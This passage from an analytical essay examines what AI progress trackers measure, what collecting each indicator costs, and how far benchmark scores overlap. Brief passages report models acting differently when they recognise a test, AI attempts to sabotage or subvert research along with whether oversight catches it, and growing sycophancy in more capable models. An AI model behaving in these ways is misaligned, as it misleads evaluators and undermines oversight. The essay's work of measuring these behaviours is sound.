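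The estimates have also changed between drafts. An earlier version of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reported a delay of 1.6 years and, in the experiment, a 17 per cent fall in individual payoffs and a 54 per cent fall in the chance of finding the best option. The last figure has barely changed since, which makes it the most reliable of the three.

### A preparedness index and a pandemic

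The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually early test of whether the Global Health Security Index predicted anything. The index was first published in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, and aimed to score how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its assessors use publicly available information, and many of its indicators concern formal capacities, such as whether a country has an emergency plan, rehearses it and has laboratories that can test for priority diseases.

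The Global Health Security Index did poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared Index scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, which means that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary World Health Organization assessment that uses outside evaluators, had a correlation of 0.37 with deaths. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but this agreement did not guarantee that either could predict deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached the conclusion in its title for the mostly wealthy members of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most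 published assessments found that the Index failed its first real test.

These comparisons had two serious flaws. Countries that score well on the Index tend to have good laboratories and records, so they count more of their dead. They also tend to have older populations, for whom the virus was far more dangerous. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) attribute about 47 per cent of the variation in countries' infection-fatality ratios to age structure.

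*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that official figures captured 75 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. A 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with death counts that were 10.6 per cent more complete. After correction for under-counting and age, the same difference in score was associated with a death rate 15.7 per cent lower after 100 days and 10.3 per cent lower after 300 days, although the confidence interval for the 300-day figure just touches zero.

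Other studies had similar results. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared the Index with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal years. Across 183 countries, the correlation was +0.11 before adjustment for age and −0.39 after. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the Index's correlation with the death rate in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom changed over time, from +0.52 early in the pandemic to none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

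The evidence that the Index worked is mixed. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for age and under-reporting, in 177 countries up to September 2021, and found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust in government and in other people, and with less corruption, tended to have lower infection rates. They calculate that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40 per cent of infections.

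The 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues relies on death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which models deaths where records are poor. When the team used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the result disappeared. The main analysis also uses the 2021 edition of the Index, which came out during the pandemic. Only the 2019 edition, which Bollyky and colleagues used, was a forecast. According to the Index's website, staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the Index, worked on the 2023 analysis.

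*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the 2021 edition of the Index with excess mortality in 59 countries that had complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had both higher scores (an average of 57.9, versus 47.4 for emerging economies) and fewer excess deaths, and within each group the association was not statistically significant in most years. The Index may therefore largely reflect wealth and sound institutions. This is uncertain because the groups are small and the 2023 analysis still found an association after adjusting for national income.

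The Index shows that formal capacities can be poor predictors, but it doesn't show that indicators requiring more effort to measure would have predicted more, as a streetlight effect would imply. In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the correlation with excess deaths was −0.12 for rehearsing response plans, −0.03 for emergency response operations and −0.60 for government effectiveness. But government effectiveness was already in the Index, and the assessors had scored it from public information like everything else. The World Health Organization's evaluations, which take far more effort than reading published documents, did no better in the early comparisons.

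### What carries over to AI trackers

The free-rider problem applies best to AI indicators. An organisation that runs an uplift trial pays the full cost, but once it publishes the result, every other tracker can quote it for free. Meanwhile, public benchmark scores and compute estimates are free, available today and accurate enough to be useful, much like the ruby. In the earlier example, ten organisations all searched under the lamp because none could afford to search the park. The model by Hoelzemann and colleagues adds a reason why organisations that could afford it might also stay under the lamp.

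If that is what happens, trackers that benefit from having their own data, for example by gaining subscribers or a reputation for being first, should collect more new data than trackers that don't. The experiment with rivalry supports this only by analogy, and trackers may have motives that the players lacked, such as a public mission.

Other features of the experiment fit trackers poorly. Its players choose projects, and a player who takes the ruby gives up the chance to explore another mountain in that period. A tracker can publish benchmark scores and a trial result together, although both draw on its budget. Players also learn what a mountain was worth as soon as the period ends, while people who choose an indicator may wait years to learn whether it predicted anything, and might never find out.

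The experiment also can't show that the difficulty of collecting data causes the neglect. Every unknown mountain is equally easy to explore, and players are drawn to the ruby because they know its value. The findings on mouse genes come closer, since they show that scientists started with whatever was easiest to study. Starting there is often sensible, as the search rule implies, and it doesn't mean that scientists never study anything else.

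The pandemic studies also show that checking an index against reported outcomes can be misleading. Suppose somebody tested ratings of AI companies' security by counting the intrusions each company reports. A company with good monitoring would detect more intrusions and might look worse than one that noticed nothing, just as well-prepared countries seemed to suffer more deaths. Epidemiologists could partly correct for this because most deaths are recorded even when nobody tests for the virus, but the theft of an AI model's files may leave no trace outside the company.

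## Counts of what AI trackers contain and what each indicator costs to collect

There appears to be no published audit of what AI trackers contain, and the closest works cover other topics. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) reviews indexes of national and regional progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* examines methods for predicting when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It reports that forecasters lack benchmarks that resist gaming and a continuous view of what models can do, but its summary doesn't count what trackers already publish.

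### A small count

A rough count is still possible from what trackers publish about themselves. The one below covers four lists:

- the 15 datasets that Epoch AI offered on its website in September 2026
- the ten newest articles in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, on 24 November 2026
- the 16 tests on the AI Dashboard, a set of model rankings that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described in December 2025
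- the seven indicators under "Current Harms" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety.

Each dataset, test, indicator or article counts as one item and goes in the column that best fits its main figure. Chip sales and company finances go under compute or spending. The security column covers only AI developers' own systems.

| List | Items | Benchmark | Compute or spending | Usage | Incident | Security | Uplift | Other |
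|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, datasets | 15 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, newest articles | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Center for AI Safety, dashboard | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future of Life Institute, "Current Harms" only | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Thirteen of Epoch's 15 datasets cover benchmarks, compute or spending, which fits the critics' description. The other two are a poll on who uses AI and a count of known security flaws in all kinds of software and hardware. That count doesn't show how well AI companies guard their models. None of the four lists has an item on laboratory security or uplift.

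Benchmarks' share of Epoch's items depends heavily on what counts as one item. Epoch's main benchmark dataset holds results from more than 40 evaluations. If each evaluation counted separately, and the two other benchmark entries were excluded to avoid double counting, benchmarks would make up at least 40 of 52 items, or 77 per cent. Counted by dataset, they make up 20 per cent, and Epoch looks much more like a tracker of computing hardware.

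Much of that hardware data takes considerable work to collect. Epoch AI tracks the construction of data centres through satellite images and building permits, and it estimates, with a margin of error, how much computing power each leading developer uses. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chip sales figures are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. A tracker can quote Epoch's estimates for free, but producing them takes more work than copying benchmark scores, so critics who class the two together are partly wrong about the effort involved.

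When Epoch AI announced its data hub, the hub held two datasets, both about AI models. Epoch has since added the poll and the data on security flaws, but most of the growth has been in chips, data centres and company finances.

The ten newest articles show a different balance, with three on usage and one on incidents. One reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Another compares polls from June and September and finds no detectable rise in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents. Ten articles are a small sample, and one of the usage articles, on what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents, could arguably be classed as spending. Even so, an organisation best known for compute data is now collecting much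 of what critics say trackers leave out.

The AI Dashboard fits the critics' description completely. *AISN #66*, the same newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the dashboard's text and vision rankings use five benchmarks each. The risk ranking averages six more into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In December 2025 the newsletter called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model because it averaged 33.6. That score covers only how the model behaved in six tests and would stay the same if Anthropic, its developer, left the model's files unguarded, so a reader could easily take "safest" to mean more than it does.

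### Trackers that borrow their benchmarks

The AI Safety Index is harder to reconcile with the omission claim. It takes two of its four benchmark indicators from Stanford's HELM project, one from the TrustLLM benchmark and one from the Center for AI Safety. The other three indicators under "Current Harms" cover watermarking, user privacy, and whether companies protect their safeguards from being removed by fine-tuning (further training). The Index's five other domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

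These domains need evidence that no leaderboard provides. The Future of Life Institute's company survey had 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, nine on safety practices and teams, six on outside testing before release, and three on AI systems that companies run internally. The newest edition of its index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), criticises the safety frameworks of five large developers because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

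The institute copies scores that others have already paid for and puts its own effort into collecting what nobody else does, which is close to what the search rule recommends. Its survey is weaker because the answers come from the companies being assessed. Borrowing scores also creates overlap between trackers, so if the Index and the AI Dashboard agree about a model, that may be partly because they use the same tests.

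Stanford's annual AI Index is broader still. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters and 373 pages. The chapter on technical performance takes up 58 pages, or 16 per cent, slightly fewer than the chapter on the economy. Other chapters cover science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Page counts are a crude guide, since a chapter on medicine can consist largely of medical benchmarks, but they show that the AI Index is not mainly a list of leaderboards.

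The AI Index, too, relies on tests developed elsewhere when it covers safety. A headline finding in its chapter on the subject, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), comes from the AILuminate benchmark. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, and all the models tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around their safeguards.

### Other places where the light is good

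A tracker can avoid benchmarks and still collect whatever data is easy to get. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a site with live data on AI that draws on Google search trends, AI demographics from a survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and counts of models and datasets from sites including Hugging Face, where developers share them. Others had already gathered all of this for other purposes. People who ask questions on a programmers' forum are unlikely to be typical of people who use AI at work.

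*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of AI agents on the market. It uses only public information in English and Mandarin, and says it may therefore miss companies' internal evaluations and risk management. It also says that agents running inside AI companies remain much more opaque than those on sale. An indicator set like this contains few scores, but its coverage is still limited to what companies publish.

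News coverage also skews databases of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that public databases based on news reports now list thousands of incidents but capture only a fraction of all harms. They overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse ones. For example, a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice is unlikely to make the news.

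This shortage helps explain why AI risk analysts rely so much on benchmarks. To estimate how dangerous a product is, an analyst needs to know how many people it harmed and how many used it in a way that could have harmed them. If the number of reported cases doubles, the product may have become more dangerous, its user base may have doubled, or journalists may have become interested. A benchmark avoids these problems because it can produce a score for every model, often on the day of release.

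But the number can be convenient and still be a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues list benchmarks and model evaluations among the common tools of risk analysis but describe several problems with them. Scores can bunch near the maximum and no longer distinguish models. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Test conditions also differ from real use, so the results can miss risks that arise when people use AI for something new. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks are rigorous, so even a long list of scores may contain little solid information about capability.

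Incident data can still be useful. The incident framework estimates trends in harm and in exposure separately, much as epidemiologists do for a disease that doctors under-report. According to its test case on conversational AI and self-harm, a meaningful analysis is possible with today's flawed public data.

### Lists that start from data and lists that start from questions

The way people compile a list affects what ends up on it. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, launched a collection of measurements of AI progress. The EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start dealing with as legal, political and technical safety issues. It gathered results from blog posts, websites that collate scores in particular subfields, and review articles. It went to research papers only where those sources had nothing.

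The group had a policy question, but its method could only return results that researchers had already published, and these couldn't show whether AI was about to cause legal trouble. In its announcement, the group acknowledged that many problems in AI are still so hard that no good datasets or benchmarks exist for tracking them, and it asked readers what was missing. Starting with existing results was reasonable because nobody in the field had put them in one place.

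The opposite approach is to decide what one would want to know first, then look for measurements. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half to discuss how far AI might automate AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) present 14 indicators from a longer list that participants generated and ranked. They mark six as especially feasible to collect now and six as especially valuable, with only three marked as both.

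| | Especially valuable | Not marked as especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Especially feasible now | Length of task AI can complete; pace of AI research progress; researchers' impressions | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for running experiments; gap between internal and public models |
| Not marked as feasible now | "Messy" tasks; learning on the fly; size and difficulty of tasks that companies delegate to AI | Benchmarks for research ideas; benchmarks for strategy; research spending; hiring patterns; changes in what human researchers do |

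Three of the 14 indicators are marked as both easy to collect and especially valuable, close to the 2.6 expected by chance if feasibility and value were unrelated (6 × 6 / 14). The easy indicators in this list are therefore no less valuable than the others on average, but an organisation that collected only those would miss half of the most valuable ones. Of the four benchmarks designed specifically for AI research, two are marked as easy and none as especially valuable.

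Messy tasks are the clearest example of work that is neglected because it is hard to measure. They have vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with, or no clear test of success. Toner and colleagues say they are "drastically underrepresented" in current evaluations because clean tasks are easier to specify and to score repeatedly. Company secrecy has little to do with this, since outsiders can also see that office work is messy.

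Although the list started from a question, seven of its 14 indicators are benchmarks or would need something like one. Some of these tests don't exist yet, so a collection of published results couldn't include them. The other seven indicators are signs from inside AI companies, such as how many of the tasks in a research project go to AI agents.

The workshop also suggests that a costly indicator may not settle the disagreement behind a decision, even if it is relevant to that decision. Participants who expected explosive progress and those who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggled with a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau would see a limit on its general intelligence, while those expecting explosive progress would see poor software tools that somebody would soon fix.

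A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), tried to start from questions and answer them with existing tests. It takes the risk categories in the European Union's code of practice for AI and attaches benchmarks to each. Its designers concede that translating a legal category into a technical measurement takes judgement, that experts may disagree about which benchmarks are the best evidence, and that coverage is uneven across risks. Manipulation is one of the difficult cases, because rewording a test of it tends to change what the test measures. Still, fixing the categories before looking for data has an advantage. An empty row on the dashboard shows users that nobody has a good test for that risk, whereas a collection like the digital rights group's doesn't show what is missing.

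Many rows would still be empty for AI research automation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) said in August 2026 that even basic metrics, such as how research effort is split between people and AI, "still need to be developed and rigorously measured".

### Making, running and copying a benchmark

Reiter complains about benchmarks that are easy to run and that measure things that are easy to measure. These are two separate ways to save effort, and people who compile trackers have a third, which is to copy a score that somebody else has produced. Critics who call benchmarks "cheap" often don't say which of the three they mean.

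Making a benchmark can be very expensive because designers have to write the tasks, check the answers and often pay experts to attempt the tasks for comparison. More realistic benchmarks cost more. Toner and colleagues know of no benchmarks that test whether AI can come up with research ideas or direct a research programme. A realistic one would probably need working code for training and running models, datasets, and records of past experiments. The simplest way to get all this would be to copy a real research environment. But private environments are available only inside the companies that own them, and public ones may be in the models' training data, so the models could have seen the answers.

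Once a benchmark exists, an evaluator pays for computing and engineers' time. Chan and colleagues note that engineers may need to test several scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a test run that costs $1,000 today would cost between about $1 and $111 next year.

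That saving applies to repeating an old measurement. A tracker usually wants the newest models on the hardest tests, and its costs may not fall, because newer models attempt longer tasks and use more computing. Toner and colleagues think AI would have to complete tasks that take people months before it could automate most AI research. They also expect it to become difficult to build realistic tests that evaluators can run at reasonable cost. If so, the most informative benchmarks will gradually lose the convenience that made benchmarks popular.

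Copying a score costs almost nothing. The digital rights group did it in 2017, and the AI Safety Index and Stanford's AI Index still do it. But a tracker that copies scores has no control over how the tests were run. Chan and colleagues point out that results can depend on how an evaluator sets up the task and which scaffold the model uses, so scores from different sources are hard to compare. The Center for AI Safety runs every model on the same tests itself, which costs more but gives a fair comparison.

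The cost explanation is therefore most convincing for copied scores. Because of the free-rider problem, trackers would tend to use the same public scores even if those scores had cost more to produce than a trial with people.

### Fourteen metrics rated for difficulty and sensitivity

Chan and colleagues rate 14 metrics separately for feasibility and sensitivity. The metrics would show how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Feasibility is roughly how little work a measurement would take, mostly for a company that already has access to the data. These separate ratings help test whether trackers leave indicators out because they take too much work to collect.

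| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
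| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How a company divides its compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
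| Defects in AI-made research outputs | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The indicators at the top of the table are the ones the critics would expect. Companies commonly report scores on research tasks, which are easy to produce and safe to share. Several companies also publish tests for misaligned behaviour.

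Cost can't explain the results in the middle of the table. A personnel department already knows the number, level and pay of the company's researchers, so compiling the figures takes little extra work. But publishing salaries could invite public criticism and cause bad feeling among colleagues, and performance targets could reveal what the company is working on. Outsiders can get a rough headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but the other figures stay private. Listing the permissions given to AI agents would also take little extra work. Any company that lets agents modify its code or start training runs has already had to decide what they may do without asking, and would only need to write those decisions down systematically. But a detailed list could show an attacker where the weak points are.

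Compute provides something close to a natural experiment for separating secrecy from collection difficulty. Companies track their compute closely because they have to plan and pay for it. But Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The figure had not become harder for those companies to look up, so secrecy explains the change much better than collection difficulty does. Outsiders who could once have copied the number now have to estimate it.

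Other rows do support the explanation that trackers leave out what is hard to collect. A trial comparing AI systems, people and mixed teams is low to moderate in sensitivity, but it needs skilled participants, rules for how they work with the AI, and matching sets of tasks. Tracking researchers' time would need new software to classify what is on their screens and a way to handle their privacy. Four of the 14 metrics are rated at least moderate to high for feasibility and at least moderate for sensitivity. Another three are harder to collect but less sensitive. If trackers lack all seven, the reason is probably sensitivity for the first four and difficulty of collection for the other three.

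Metrics that are hard to collect also tend to be sensitive. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is about −0.46, although with only 14 metrics this could be chance. For example, a company would need engineers and computing power to detect real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and publishing a count could damage confidence in its products and reveal its vulnerabilities. Removing only one of these obstacles might not get the count published.

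How sensitive a developer considers an indicator can also depend on the result. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to advertise gains in compute efficiency, because these show research skill, and lagging companies to be reluctant to share theirs. They think that companies whose oversight catches most sabotage might publish that too. Toner and colleagues give three explanations for why company data is patchy, without saying which matters most: companies lack a reason to spend much on collecting it, some of it is sensitive, and some companies share selectively to attract investors.

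Whether a company lets a figure be published may depend on what it shows. An Epoch article from October 2026 reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. This measure is close to the division of compute between activities, which Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive, and the underlying data almost certainly came from OpenAI. A steep rise suits a company that has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI would have allowed the figure to be published if spending had been flat.

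All of these ratings are judgements informed by a workshop and a survey, and nobody has measured how much money or time collecting the metrics would take. The ratings are also not entirely consistent with the paper's advice. Chan and colleagues rate the metric on AI's role in high-stakes decisions low to moderate for feasibility, yet recommend it to companies as one of the most feasible places to start. The metrics concern AI research inside companies. A trial of whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous laboratory work might be much more sensitive than a trial with programmers, because the result could help people who want to cause harm.

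Staff surveys don't fit any of the three explanations well. They are highly feasible and low in sensitivity, and Toner and colleagues mark researchers' impressions as both easy to collect and especially valuable. In at least one case, Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate the job of a junior researcher and reported the answers. Chan and colleagues describe the remaining work as writing the questions and running the surveys at regular intervals. Self-reports can mislead, which may have put some people off. An indicator that is easy to collect, harmless and useful may also be missing because nobody has made it their job to collect it.

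## Statistical studies of how far benchmark scores and compute estimates repeat each other

Epoch AI compared how each pair of 17 benchmarks in its main dataset ranked the models they had in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. (A later passage on the same page swaps these last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Benchmarks from different categories therefore rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same category do, which supports the claim that benchmarks duplicate each other's information.

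Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. For someone choosing between this year's leading models, a second benchmark is probably more useful than the figure of 0.73 suggests.

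### One capability per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

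1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that point. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 33 per cent for GPT-4o, whose capability the team estimates at 1.77, and 88 per cent for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, whose estimate is 2.65.

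Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used overlaps between models' tests to make up for the missing scores. Suppose an old model has scores on tests A and B, and a new model has scores on B and C. Their scores on B show how much better the new model is, and the new model's score on C then shows how much harder C is than A. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

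Only the gap between C and D affects a score, so adding 100 to both would fit the data equally well. To fix the scale, the team sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy older benchmark, to zero and its slope to one. The public version of the index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the method.

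A capability index that gives each model one number predicts benchmark scores well, which it would not do if benchmarks measured unrelated skills. Its predictions account for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. The index was fitted to these same scores, so predicting results on a new benchmark would be a harder test. But Ho and colleagues also found that the index accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. A tracker that lists the time horizon next to the index therefore gains less information than it might appear to.

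The index can't detect duplicates. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count twice without any new data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. As researchers publish more tests of that kind, the index increasingly measures mathematics and reasoning.

### How much the first component explains

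Principal component analysis measures overlap more directly. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the first sum accounted for all the variation, one benchmark would be enough to capture the differences between models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early application of principal component analysis to benchmark scores, used 12 capability benchmarks. The first component explained 78 per cent of the variance in scores among 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants, and 71 per cent among 26 chat models. For the chat models, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.675. This average and the 71 per cent figure give nearly the same information, because if every pair of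 the 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.675, the first component would explain 70 per cent of the variance.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a lower share, about half, for benchmarks created since 2023. This may mean newer benchmarks overlap less, because they include tests of agents that operate a computer or run a simulated factory. But the two studies used different models and methods. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could have moved the share in either direction.

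The second component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's choice to focus on coding agents.

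One component may explain so much because models have a deep general ability that improves everything at once. Or developers may work on many unrelated skills separately and improve all of them in every release because customers demand it. The scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use benchmarks in place of other indicators. A rising index would be a reasonable guide to skills nobody has tested if models have a deep general ability, but otherwise it would be a guide only to skills that developers have worked on.

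The evidence so far is mixed. Claudiness slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Evidence against that explanation comes from a set of puzzles from an undisclosed game, described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Models have improved at the puzzles, although it seems unlikely that developers trained them on that game.

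Even the number of components is uncertain. In two 2023 analyses compared in the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only a general factor. The blog attributes the difference to these analyses lacking the varied, carefully chosen tests that psychologists spent decades developing for people.

### What remains after the general factor

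In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed models' answers to individual questions instead of only their total scores. They used data from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. They preferred a description in which each model has one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark.

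The general ability rose steeply and consistently with model size. Size had little effect on the specific abilities, except the one measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The other specific abilities depended more on how developers had tuned the models. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the specific part of IFEval, which tests instruction following, and worse on the specific part of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. These benchmarks therefore contain separate information, but much of it concerns tuning and would be lost in an overall average.

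Hardy and colleagues also come close to measuring whether the benchmarks' errors are correlated. None of the statistical descriptions they tried fully explained how strongly questions on different benchmarks were related. Models therefore seem to share tendencies that affect their answers on several tests but are unrelated to the abilities the tests are meant to measure. The study has no outside measure of performance, such as results from people at work, so it can't show how much these tendencies distort estimates of a model's usefulness.

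The top of a ranking is also much less stable than the rest. When the team re-ranked the models by general ability, the new order had a correlation of 0.86 with the published one. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1 per cent did. Many entries on this leaderboard are slight variations on the same few models, so close scores are expected, and a ranking of a dozen rival commercial models might be more stable. Still, agreement across a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that its first place is meaningful.

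### Safety tests that follow capability

A tracker might try to reduce duplication by adding benchmarks described as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues tested this approach by comparing chat models' safety benchmark scores with the models' first component and training compute. In the table below, higher scores mean safer behaviour, as each benchmark's designers define it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
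|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
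| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The first four are related to capability about as closely as capability benchmarks are to one another, or more closely. A developer could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

The two bias tests add the most information beyond capability scores. But Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with those scores doesn't make a test good.

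Sycophancy is unusual because its scores are as predictable from capability as those of many ordinary benchmarks, but the more capable models did worse, flattering users more. Statistically, the indicator therefore repeats information a tracker already has. But a reader who saw only rising capability scores would not know that sycophancy was getting worse, so the indicator was worth having at least until somebody had established the relationship.

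The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues measured how well models judged their own uncertainty on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Results under one common rule, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.20 under another rule, which measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. An organisation could therefore reduce overlap by changing the scoring rule instead of adding a new test.

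All of these results come from models available by mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Developers have since changed how they train models, so the individual correlations may no longer hold, particularly for behaviour such as flattery that developers can train against.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Some developers report their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page sets out two main methods. The first counts the operations:

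compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would be a tenth as large.

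The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

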